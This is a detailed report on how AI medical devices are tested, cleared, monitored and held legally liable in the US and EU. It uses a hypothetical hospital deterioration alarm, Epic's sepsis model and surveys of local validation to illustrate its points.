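The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of the 903 devices on the list in August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218. The other 180 summaries did not make clear whether there had been one.

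| Design of the clinical study | Devices | Share of the 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 259 | 51.3% |
| Retrospective, on existing records or images | 193 | 38.2% |
| Prospective, not randomised | 41 | 8.1% |
| Randomised | 12 | 2.4% |

Only 29% of the 505 devices had results reported separately by sex, and 23% by age. The true share of prospective studies could be higher than the table shows, because half the summaries don't give a study design. But a developer with a randomised trial would have a strong reason to mention it, so the figure for randomised trials is probably close to complete at the time of authorisation.

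Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 (2.5%) of 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial, and only three (0.2%) to a trial of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or serious illness. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 28 of them used a measure such as diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome.

The title of their paper says "3 actually tested on patient outcomes", which is more than the method supports. The team found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages. Developers write those summaries when they apply, so the summaries would usually omit trials that began after clearance or that hospitals ran independently. This also explains why Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies among fewer devices. Three is best read as the number of products whose developers could cite a trial of patient outcomes at the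 time of authorisation, which is still remarkably few.

The clinical evidence that developers submit in Europe is not public, so published research gives a better picture of European products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products with a CE mark and sorted them by a scale that resembles the five steps, from technical feasibility to the effect on society. In 2020, 36% of the products then on sale had at least one paper, rising to 66% by March 2023. The share with evidence beyond accuracy, for example on radiologists' decisions or on costs, rose from 18% to 31%.

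Part of this progress comes from products having been on the market longer. Among the 85 products in both surveys, 81% had a paper by 2023. The newer papers also drew more often on data from several hospitals (41%, up from 30%) and from several makes of scanner. But they were no more likely to be prospective (16% were) or independent of the company selling the product (fewer than half were). A hospital that buys a product in its first year on the market will probably still find little about it beyond the company's own figures.

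### Do developers recall untested products more often?

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for FDA-cleared devices without reported validation as for those with it, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and specialty. Of the 950 devices studied, 60 had been recalled, some several times, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance.

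Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices. Developers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. The link was much weaker after adjustment for other characteristics. Devices whose summaries did not state whether a study had been done had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference.

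Hardware probably accounts for some of the gap between the two results, because a product can be recalled for a fault unrelated to its algorithm, such as an overheating scanner. Developers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of those that were purely software. Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a product included hardware, and Lee and colleagues did not. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and companies had reported after sale. If poor validation leads to problems and those problems lead to recalls, that adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for.

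The two studies together make a link plausible but do not establish that testing prevents recalls. Recalls are also a crude measure of harm. If the ward model missed too many patients over 85, nurses would see only that some very old patients had died, and perhaps nobody would report the software.

### Should trials come first?

Like Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast AI devices with drugs, which normally need clinical trials before sale. They attribute the difference to incentives as well as law. Start-ups need clearance to attract their next investors, and health insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it has improved anyone's health. A developer that runs a trial voluntarily spends money and time while its competitors are already selling. These incentives are a strong reason to expect that few developers will run trials unless a regulator or a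 large buyer requires them.

The comparison with drugs fits only some products. Radiologists can judge scan-sharpening software by looking at the scans it produces. The ward model is more like a drug, because nobody can work out its overall effect from its accuracy. It may bring a nurse to one patient in time but draw that nurse away from another.

The main objection to compulsory trials is delay. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. It enrolled the first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. With AI, slightly fewer women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Women elsewhere could have benefited years earlier. Kaiser Permanente has estimated that its alarm prevents more than 500 deaths a year, so a long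 wait for a similar system could mean many preventable deaths. But this argument assumes that the product works, and Epic's customers could have made the same argument for its sepsis alarm.

Models also change faster than researchers can finish trials. By the time the MASAI results appeared, the developer was selling a newer version of the software. Freyer and colleagues observe that regulators authorising a system can validate the version they receive but cannot guarantee how it will behave later if it keeps learning. A trial of a hospital alarm, though, tests the threshold, who responds and how quickly, as well as the model, so an update that ranks patients slightly better is unlikely to make a helpful alarm harmful. The developer could repeat the accuracy tests for every version and reserve new trials for changes to the threshold, the intended patients or the staff's response.

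Regulators can also choose a compromise between requiring a full trial before sale and requiring none. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the developer supplies confirmatory data. NICE does something similar in its early value assessments, which can recommend that the NHS use a promising product while the company collects more evidence. In January 2025 it recommended four AI tools for finding fractures on X-rays on this basis. The risk is that developers may never supply the evidence. Drug companies that received early approval have often been late with the confirmatory trials they promised, and a hospital that has reorganised its night shifts around an alarm will not want to switch it off.

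For the ward model, a deadline would work best with a randomised rollout. Group B and other early buyers could switch the alarm on ward by ward, in random order, until every ward has it, and compare patients on wards that have the alarm with patients on wards still waiting. Suppose 15% of patients who reach the alert threshold normally die within 30 days, and the alarm cuts those deaths by 16%, as Escobar and colleagues found. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 3,200 such patients in each group, and more in practice, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. That is too many for one small hospital, but several hospitals could probably do it within two years if regulators made it a condition of continued sale.

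## What must be checked once a system is in use?

Suppose a warning model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It raises an alert for 80% of the patients who later deteriorate and raises no alert for 90% of those who do not. Two hospitals install the same version with the same threshold. In the first, 10% of patients deteriorate, and in the second, 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital (10%) | Second hospital (2%) |
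|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients who remain stable | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

The share in the last row is the positive predictive value. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a proportion *p* of patients who deteriorate, it equals *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). Nurses at the first hospital find a deteriorating patient behind almost one in two alerts, compared with one in seven at the second. After a few weeks, nurses at the second hospital may well respond to alerts more slowly. The hospital might not be able to foresee this from the developer's test results, even if they were reported honestly.

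### Local validation

Local validation means testing a system on a health provider's own patients, before or during use there. The calculation above gives the simplest reason for it, but assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, when in practice they also vary. Group B's nurses may record breathing rates less often than Group A's, or its patients may have more chronic illness, so that readings considered abnormal in most people are usual for them.

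Group B could validate the ward model by running it silently, so that the software calculates scores but staff do not see them. After three months, its analysts would compare the scores with what happened to the patients, overall and by age, sex and ethnic group. They would then choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than the night shift can answer. If Group B has 20,000 admissions a year and 2% of patients deteriorate, three months will yield about 100 cases. That is enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about eight percentage points, but too few to measure it precisely for patients over 85.

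### Drift

A system that passes this test can still get worse later, a problem called drift. Patients change when a hospital opens a cancer unit, clinical practice changes when a new drug arrives, and records change when a hospital buys monitors that take readings every five minutes. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, followed several models through nine years of US veterans' hospital records. The models increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury but continued to rank patients about equally well, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem.

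A model can also appear less accurate because staff act on its alerts. Suppose nurses at the first hospital in the table respond so well that 20 of the 80 patients who set off correct alerts never deteriorate. Those 20 alerts now count as false, so the share of correct alerts falls from 47% to 35%. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, because the hospital now has 80 deteriorations and the model flagged 60 of them. If the developer retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that such patients are safe. Group B should therefore track deaths and emergency calls as well as the accuracy of the scores, and record what staff did after each alert.

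### Epic's sepsis alarm

The best-known case of both problems is Epic's sepsis alarm. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUROC of only 0.63. The University of Michigan team applied the alarm to 38,455 hospital stays from late 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis.

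The alarm went off in 6,971 hospital stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, so 12% of alerts were correct. It missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught, so it identified only 183 patients whom they had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Epic objected that the team had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The team had also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. But Epic's objection is also a reason to validate the model locally, which many hospitals had not done before turning on the alarm.

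The pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospital. In a second study, Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in the weeks around the cancellation of elective operations in 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been right, but staff had to deal with all of them. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts in April 2020, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

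Epic revised the model in 2022, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 it released free software for testing models on local data. The same year, another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, tested the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model did about as well as guessing when the team counted only scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, because much of its apparent accuracy had come from the doctors' own orders.

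### Developers' duties after sale

Post-market monitoring is the collection of evidence about the safety and performance of a product on sale. EU device law already requires it of every developer. If the ward model is in class IIb, its developer must update a safety report at least once a year. The developer must also report any serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient died or their health unexpectedly and seriously worsened. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require the developer to collect and analyse performance data systematically for as long as the system is in use. To avoid double reporting, developers of AI medical devices will report incidents under the Act only if they involve a breach of fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

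US device law relies more on reports of visible failures. A developer must tell the FDA within 30 days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends that developers plan how to monitor performance, but the agency has no general rule requiring them to measure a cleared device's accuracy after sale.

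Incident reports are much less suitable for the ward model than for an obvious fault, such as an infusion pump that delivers ten times the intended dose. The model misses 60% of deteriorating patients even when it works as described, so a nurse who finds a patient collapsed without an alarm has no obvious fault to report. If the share of missed patients rose from 60% to 75%, staff would notice only if someone counted them.

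### Change control plans

Developers usually correct drift by retraining the model, but a significant change to a US device normally needs a new application to the FDA. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises a set of future changes along with the device, and the developer can then make them without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

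According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of the guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. It can accompany an application by any of the three main routes to market. For the ward model, it might work like this:

1. The developer lists the changes it expects to make. It will retrain the model once a year on recent admissions, with the same inputs, for the same kind of patient.
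2. It writes down the method. New data must come from at least ten hospitals, and the test data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The new version must rank patients at least as well as the old one, predict risks as accurately, and miss no more patients over 85.
3. It assesses what could go wrong. For example, retraining could improve the average but make the model worse for a small group, which is why the plan has a separate test for the oldest patients.
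4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application.
5. A year after launch, the developer retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version fails any of them, the old one stays in use.
6. If it passes, the developer releases it, revises the instructions and tells Group B what has changed.

A version for children's wards would be outside this plan and need its own application. The AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one.

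These plans are a sensible way to handle drift, since the alternative is often an outdated model. However, a new version can pass the developer's tests at ten hospitals and still do worse at Group B. It may also produce more alerts at the same threshold. Group B should run each new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks, though the FDA's guidance doesn't require this.

### Health providers' duties

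Article 26 of the AI Act will apply to the ward model from August 2028, unless the pending reform of device law removes it first. Group B will have to:

- use the system according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor how the system works, and tell the developer and the authorities about risks and serious incidents
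- suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months

Logs make it possible to find out later whether an alarm sounded at 3 a.m. and which version of the model was running. Six months is a short time to keep them, because a family may take longer than that to ask what happened. The article also does not explicitly require a hospital to measure the system's accuracy on its own patients. It ties monitoring to the developer's instructions, so a local test would be compulsory if those instructions included one.

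In the US, hospitals have ten working days to report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the developer, and serious injuries to the developer. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies whether or not the software is a device. It prohibits health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital, from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), on the government website eCFR, defines these as automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions. They include flowcharts and calculators, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

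Since May 2025, the regulation has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ward model uses age, so Group B has to list it and address the problem of missed patients over 85.

Section 92.210 is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The court did not void this section, and the US health department's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

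Enforcement of the 2024 rule may be weaker than its text suggests. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under Title VI, the older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* points out that the change is limited to Title VI, but the 2024 rule relies on Title VI's enforcement procedures. The department now says it will focus on intentional discrimination and treat statistical disparities as one kind of evidence. This focus could miss software with discriminatory effects, because hospitals rarely buy software in order to discriminate.

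Even if enforced, the regulation has a gap, because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs. The US program that underestimated Black patients' needs predicted costs and did not use race as an input, so a hospital could have left it unidentified. Only the general prohibition would have covered it. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group that supports the prohibition, also warns in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that much will depend on what counts as reasonable effort, and that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition.

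Of the bodies covered here, only the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI directly ask hospitals to test AI systems on data from their own patients. *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the seven elements of their 2025 guidance, which include continuing quality monitoring, assessment of risk and bias, and voluntary reporting of safety events. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint article in the medical journal JAMA, summarises the practical advice, which is to request the developer's data on bias, test on local data and audit regularly for bias. The trade magazine 24x7 reported plans for detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme for health systems.

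| Source | What the health provider does | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Oversees, monitors, reports and keeps logs | Yes, from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for devices |
| US device reporting rules | Reports deaths and serious injuries | Yes |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Makes reasonable efforts to find tools that use protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk | Yes |
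| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Tests on local data, monitors and audits for bias | No |

England goes further with a national standard called DCB0160, which requires any NHS organisation that installs health software, such as a hospital, to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards while the software is in use.

### How many hospitals test their models?

The main evidence comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2023 responses. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

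ONC has since published results for 2024. At first sight they show a huge improvement, with 82% of hospitals testing for accuracy and 74% for bias. But these figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models, whereas Nong and colleagues appear to have counted only those that tested most or all. The fair comparison is between hospitals that tested all or most of their models:

| Tested for | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 |
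|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 73% | 74% |

Hospitals that already tested some models seem to have begun testing more, while few other hospitals started. In 2024, 79% of hospitals also said they had evaluated or monitored at least some models after installation.

These figures are probably overestimates. Hospitals described their own practice, and they could have counted a single check of the alert rate as an evaluation. About half of the hospitals did not respond, and although ONC weighted the results to compensate, hospitals with little to report may have been less willing to answer. Another 15% of hospitals did not know whether they tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether they tested for bias. The respondent is usually the chief information officer or someone equally well informed about IT, so if they do not know, the nurses using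 the model are unlikely to know.

Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals test their models less often than others, as do hospitals that don't use the leading health record software. The news site Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those that build their own models were more likely to test. Some of the hospitals that test least also use the least AI. In 2024, only 37% of independent hospitals had predictive models, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. The gap in testing therefore affects fewer patients than it might, but it will affect more if small hospitals buy models faster than they learn to check them.

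Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test them locally than those that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. In Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers suggest that hospitals may wrongly think administrative software carries less risk. But a scheduling model that predicts missed appointments could lead a clinic to double-book the patients who have the most trouble getting there. Administrative uses are also growing fastest, according to ONC's figures. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-using hospitals with models for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and for scheduling from 51% to 67%.

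### Can small hospitals do this work?

A hospital with 25 beds has no data scientist to run these checks, and it has too few patients, which money cannot fix. Suppose a rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year installs the model from the start of this section, and 2% of its patients deteriorate. After a year, the model has caught 16 of those 20 patients. Its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%, so the hospital could not tell whether the model was excellent or mediocre, and it could learn nothing about bias.

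The hospital could still learn how much work the alarm creates. If 16 of 114 alerts were correct, the true share of correct alerts is probably between 9% and 22%, which is precise enough to decide whether the alarm's threshold suits the night shift. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. A nurse manager can record most of this in a spreadsheet.

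Nonalgorithmic illustrates why such records matter with a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so they approved more than half of the cases that the software had not. The software may have been passing difficult cases to people as intended, so this share is not a simple error rate, but without the records nobody would know how much the review changed.

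The US health department asked for views on AI in health care. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the sector wanted help with governance and with evaluating AI tools.

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah et al., 2024) proposes shared laboratories that would test products for many hospitals. A laboratory could afford the specialists and large data sets that a rural hospital lacks. Some Republican members of Congress have objected that big health systems and technology companies could judge their smaller competitors. The calculation at the start of this section suggests another limit, because a laboratory can measure sensitivity and specificity on its own data, but the share of correct alerts depends on each hospital's patients. Laboratories would be more useful if they also sent hospitals a test to run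 on local records and interpreted the results.

Registries that pool results across hospitals would deal better with small numbers. Fifty rural hospitals that each see 20 deteriorations a year would together see 1,000, enough to detect a weak model and perhaps to compare age groups. Australia's joint replacement registry is a good precedent. In 2007 it reported an unusually high failure rate for one metal hip, three years before the manufacturer recalled it worldwide. The American College of Radiology has started a registry for imaging AI. For the ward model, hospitals would have to agree on what counts as deterioration and record the version and threshold they used. Otherwise the registry would mix results from effectively different products.

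The third proposal is to make developers do the testing. ONC found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the developer of their record system, so requiring a few large companies to test their tools would reach most hospitals. In the US, however, ONC is removing those companies' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic concludes that monitoring becomes local work, which is correct for software outside device regulation.

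Of the three, a duty on developers would help small hospitals most, because the developer's software already has access to the scores and outcomes. Each month, the ward model's developer could calculate every customer's alert rate, share of correct alerts and missed cases at little cost. It could then send the counts to a registry so that others could also judge the product. Group B would still need someone to read the figures who has the authority to switch off the alarm.

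## Who is answerable when a system causes harm?

Some patients will be harmed even at hospitals that test and monitor the ward model well, because it misses most of those who deteriorate. Guidelines call for "accountability", but they use the word variously to mean moral responsibility (who deserves blame), legal liability (who has to pay compensation), and an organisation's duty to keep records and answer questions about what happened. After an injury, a nurse may deserve some blame, while the hospital's insurer pays compensation and the committee that chose the alarm threshold has to explain its choice.

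WHO's principle of responsibility and accountability covers both who answers for an error and redress for the patient. India's ICMR also puts the two together in a single principle, "accountability and liability". But when ONC asked US hospitals who was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, it meant only who had that duty within the organisation. The committees that hospitals named would not compensate patients.

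The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the authorities that license US doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and says physicians should be held accountable for any harm. Medical boards can enforce this only by disciplining the doctor. They do not award compensation and have no authority over developers.

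### A missed patient in the United States

Suppose an 87-year-old man is on one of Group B's wards with pneumonia. At 2 a.m. a nurse notices he has become confused, which can be a sign of sepsis. The ward model gives him a low score, so the nurse decides to check on him again at six instead of calling the doctor. By then he is in septic shock. He survives but needs dialysis for the rest of his life.

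In a US malpractice case, the patient has to prove that the nurse's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused his injury. An expert could testify that a nurse should call a doctor when a patient with pneumonia becomes newly confused, whatever the software shows. The low score is not a defence in itself, but the nurse's lawyer could argue that reasonable nurses rely on a tool their hospital told them to use.

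Causation may be harder to prove. The patient usually has to show that earlier treatment would more likely than not have prevented the kidney failure. Escobar and colleagues found 16% fewer deaths among high-risk patients when Kaiser Permanente's alarm was in use. Even if the alarm caused the whole difference, about five in six of the patients who died without it would have died anyway. An average cannot show what would have happened to one patient, so his experts would have to argue from his own test results. Some states also compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome.

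He would probably sue the hospital, because employers are normally liable for their nurses' negligence. He could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example if it knew that the model missed more than two thirds of deteriorating patients over 85 and still reduced its night rounds. A hospital that never checked for such failures would have to explain why, though hospitals may worry that checking creates evidence against them.

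A claim against the developer would allege a defective design or an inadequate warning. US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk score used in decisions about pre-trial release was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind a chatbot. There are few precedents from hospitals. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found only 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software, and few of those concerned AI.

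The developer could also argue that it warned the hospital. In many states, the maker of a medical product has to warn only the clinicians, and the ward model's documentation gave the figure for patients over 85. But the developer probably could not rely on its FDA clearance as a defense. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval, the most demanding FDA review, blocks many claims under state law, whereas in 1996 it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. Since 96% of AI devices took that route, their developers generally lack the protection of premarket approval.

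### What medical boards expect of doctors

According to the FSMB, a doctor who follows AI advice should be able to give a reason, and one who rejects it should document why. If the model is too complex to explain step by step, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. Following the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

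The report is not binding, but JD Supra considers it significant because the boards that the FSMB represents regulate doctors' use of AI. Some boards have adopted similar positions. In *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* (2024), the Oregon Medical Board expects doctors to understand the AI they use and guard against its biases "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice", so a doctor in Oregon cannot avoid responsibility just because the hospital bought the system.

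These expectations make sense for a doctor who asks a program about a patient and reads the answer. They do not fit the case of the missed patient well, because the doctor on call never saw the score and the nurse answers to a different licensing board. The FSMB has since set up a workgroup on AI used with little or no physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). But the ward model poses a problem even with a full staff of clinicians, because when no alarm sounds, the doctor has no advice to accept or reject.

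### The same patient in Germany

A German patient would normally claim against the hospital under the treatment contract. He has to prove an error and the harm it caused, but the Civil Code eases this burden. If the nurse did not record a necessary check, the court presumes that the check was not done. If the error was gross, the court presumes that it caused the injury. Leaving a newly confused pneumonia patient for four hours might count as a gross error. The court also presumes an error if the harm came from a risk that the hospital fully controlled, as with some faulty equipment. Whether this presumption covers a correctly installed AI system is unsettled.

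| Claim against | What he must prove in the United States | What he must prove in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Care below the professional standard, which caused the injury | Much the same, but a gross error shifts the burden of proof on causation |
| Hospital | The nurse's negligence, or its own in choosing or running the software | An error in treatment, with the presumptions in the Civil Code |
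| Developer | A defective design or inadequate warning, if the court treats software as a product | A defect that caused the injury, but no fault, with presumptions under the new law |

The new law in the last row implements an EU directive, so patients in other member states should eventually be able to bring similar claims against developers.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a directive from 1985. It counts software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, who are liable for injuries from a defective product even if they were careful. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not make them liable under the directive.

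A claim against the ward model's developer could go like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for patients over 85 and the log from that night. The order must be proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential.
3. The patient tries to prove that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds the evidence, or if the patient shows that the model broke a relevant safety law or obviously malfunctioned.
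4. If the case is still too complex to prove in the usual way, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. He does not have to explain how the AI works.
5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries, it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The directive specifically addresses products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms. A court deciding whether one is defective must consider its failure to prevent that harm. This helps the patient's case, but a smoke alarm should sound in nearly every fire, while the ward model's documentation shows that it misses most deteriorating patients. Listing a defective product's weaknesses does not make it safe. Even so, a court could reasonably accept an imperfect alarm as an addition to nurses' checks.

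His case would be much stronger if the log showed that the software had ignored his last two breathing rates. The directive will probably help patients most when software malfunctions, and least when a mediocre model works as described.

If the model was defective, the patient can claim full compensation from the developer, even though a more cautious nurse would have prevented the injury.

The definition of a manufacturer includes organisations that develop a product for their own use, so a hospital that builds its own ward model could be liable even if it was not at fault. So could a hospital that substantially modifies a purchased model outside the developer's control, for instance by retraining it without permission. Group B should therefore get the developer's written consent before adapting the model to its own patients.

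### Which countries are ready?

The directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after" that date, but a correction changed it to after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial later modification, including by a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

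Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will miss the deadline. In August, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 other states had drafts. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had published a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

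If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, a patient there generally cannot enforce it directly against a private developer. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not help the patient if that law excludes software.

National laws will also differ. Finland's draft makes developers liable even for defects they could not have discovered, while Germany keeps undiscoverability as a defence, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). The defence would not help the ward model's developer much if the complaint were about patients over 85, because the developer's own tests had revealed the problem.

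### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a person's fault and what the AI did or failed to do. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

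Some members of the European Parliament want to revive AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act is a poor substitute for liability law because it lets authorities fine companies without giving injured patients a right to compensation.

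The withdrawal matters less for the missed patient than the debate suggests. The new Product Liability Directive already covers the developer. The withdrawn proposal could have helped with a claim against the hospital, but its recitals excluded cases in which a person considered the AI's advice before acting. The nurse read the low score before deciding to wait, so the proposal might well not have helped the patient. His case would have been stronger if the nurse had never looked at the score and had relied on the absence of an alert.

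### Can clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

Making clinicians answerable for AI assumes that they can notice when it is wrong. The AI Act rests on the same assumption, since Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and remain aware of automation bias.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

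| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. No real patients were at risk, so the radiologists may also have been less careful than usual.

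*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help. This last finding matches what Jabbour and colleagues found when they gave clinicians heat maps.

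These experiments mostly test the effects of bad AI advice. The nurse's situation is closer to an omission error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines as failing to act because the AI did not prompt it. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi and colleagues, 2004), readers who used the software identified 21% of the cases in which it had failed to mark a cancer, compared with 46% for a separate group who worked without it.

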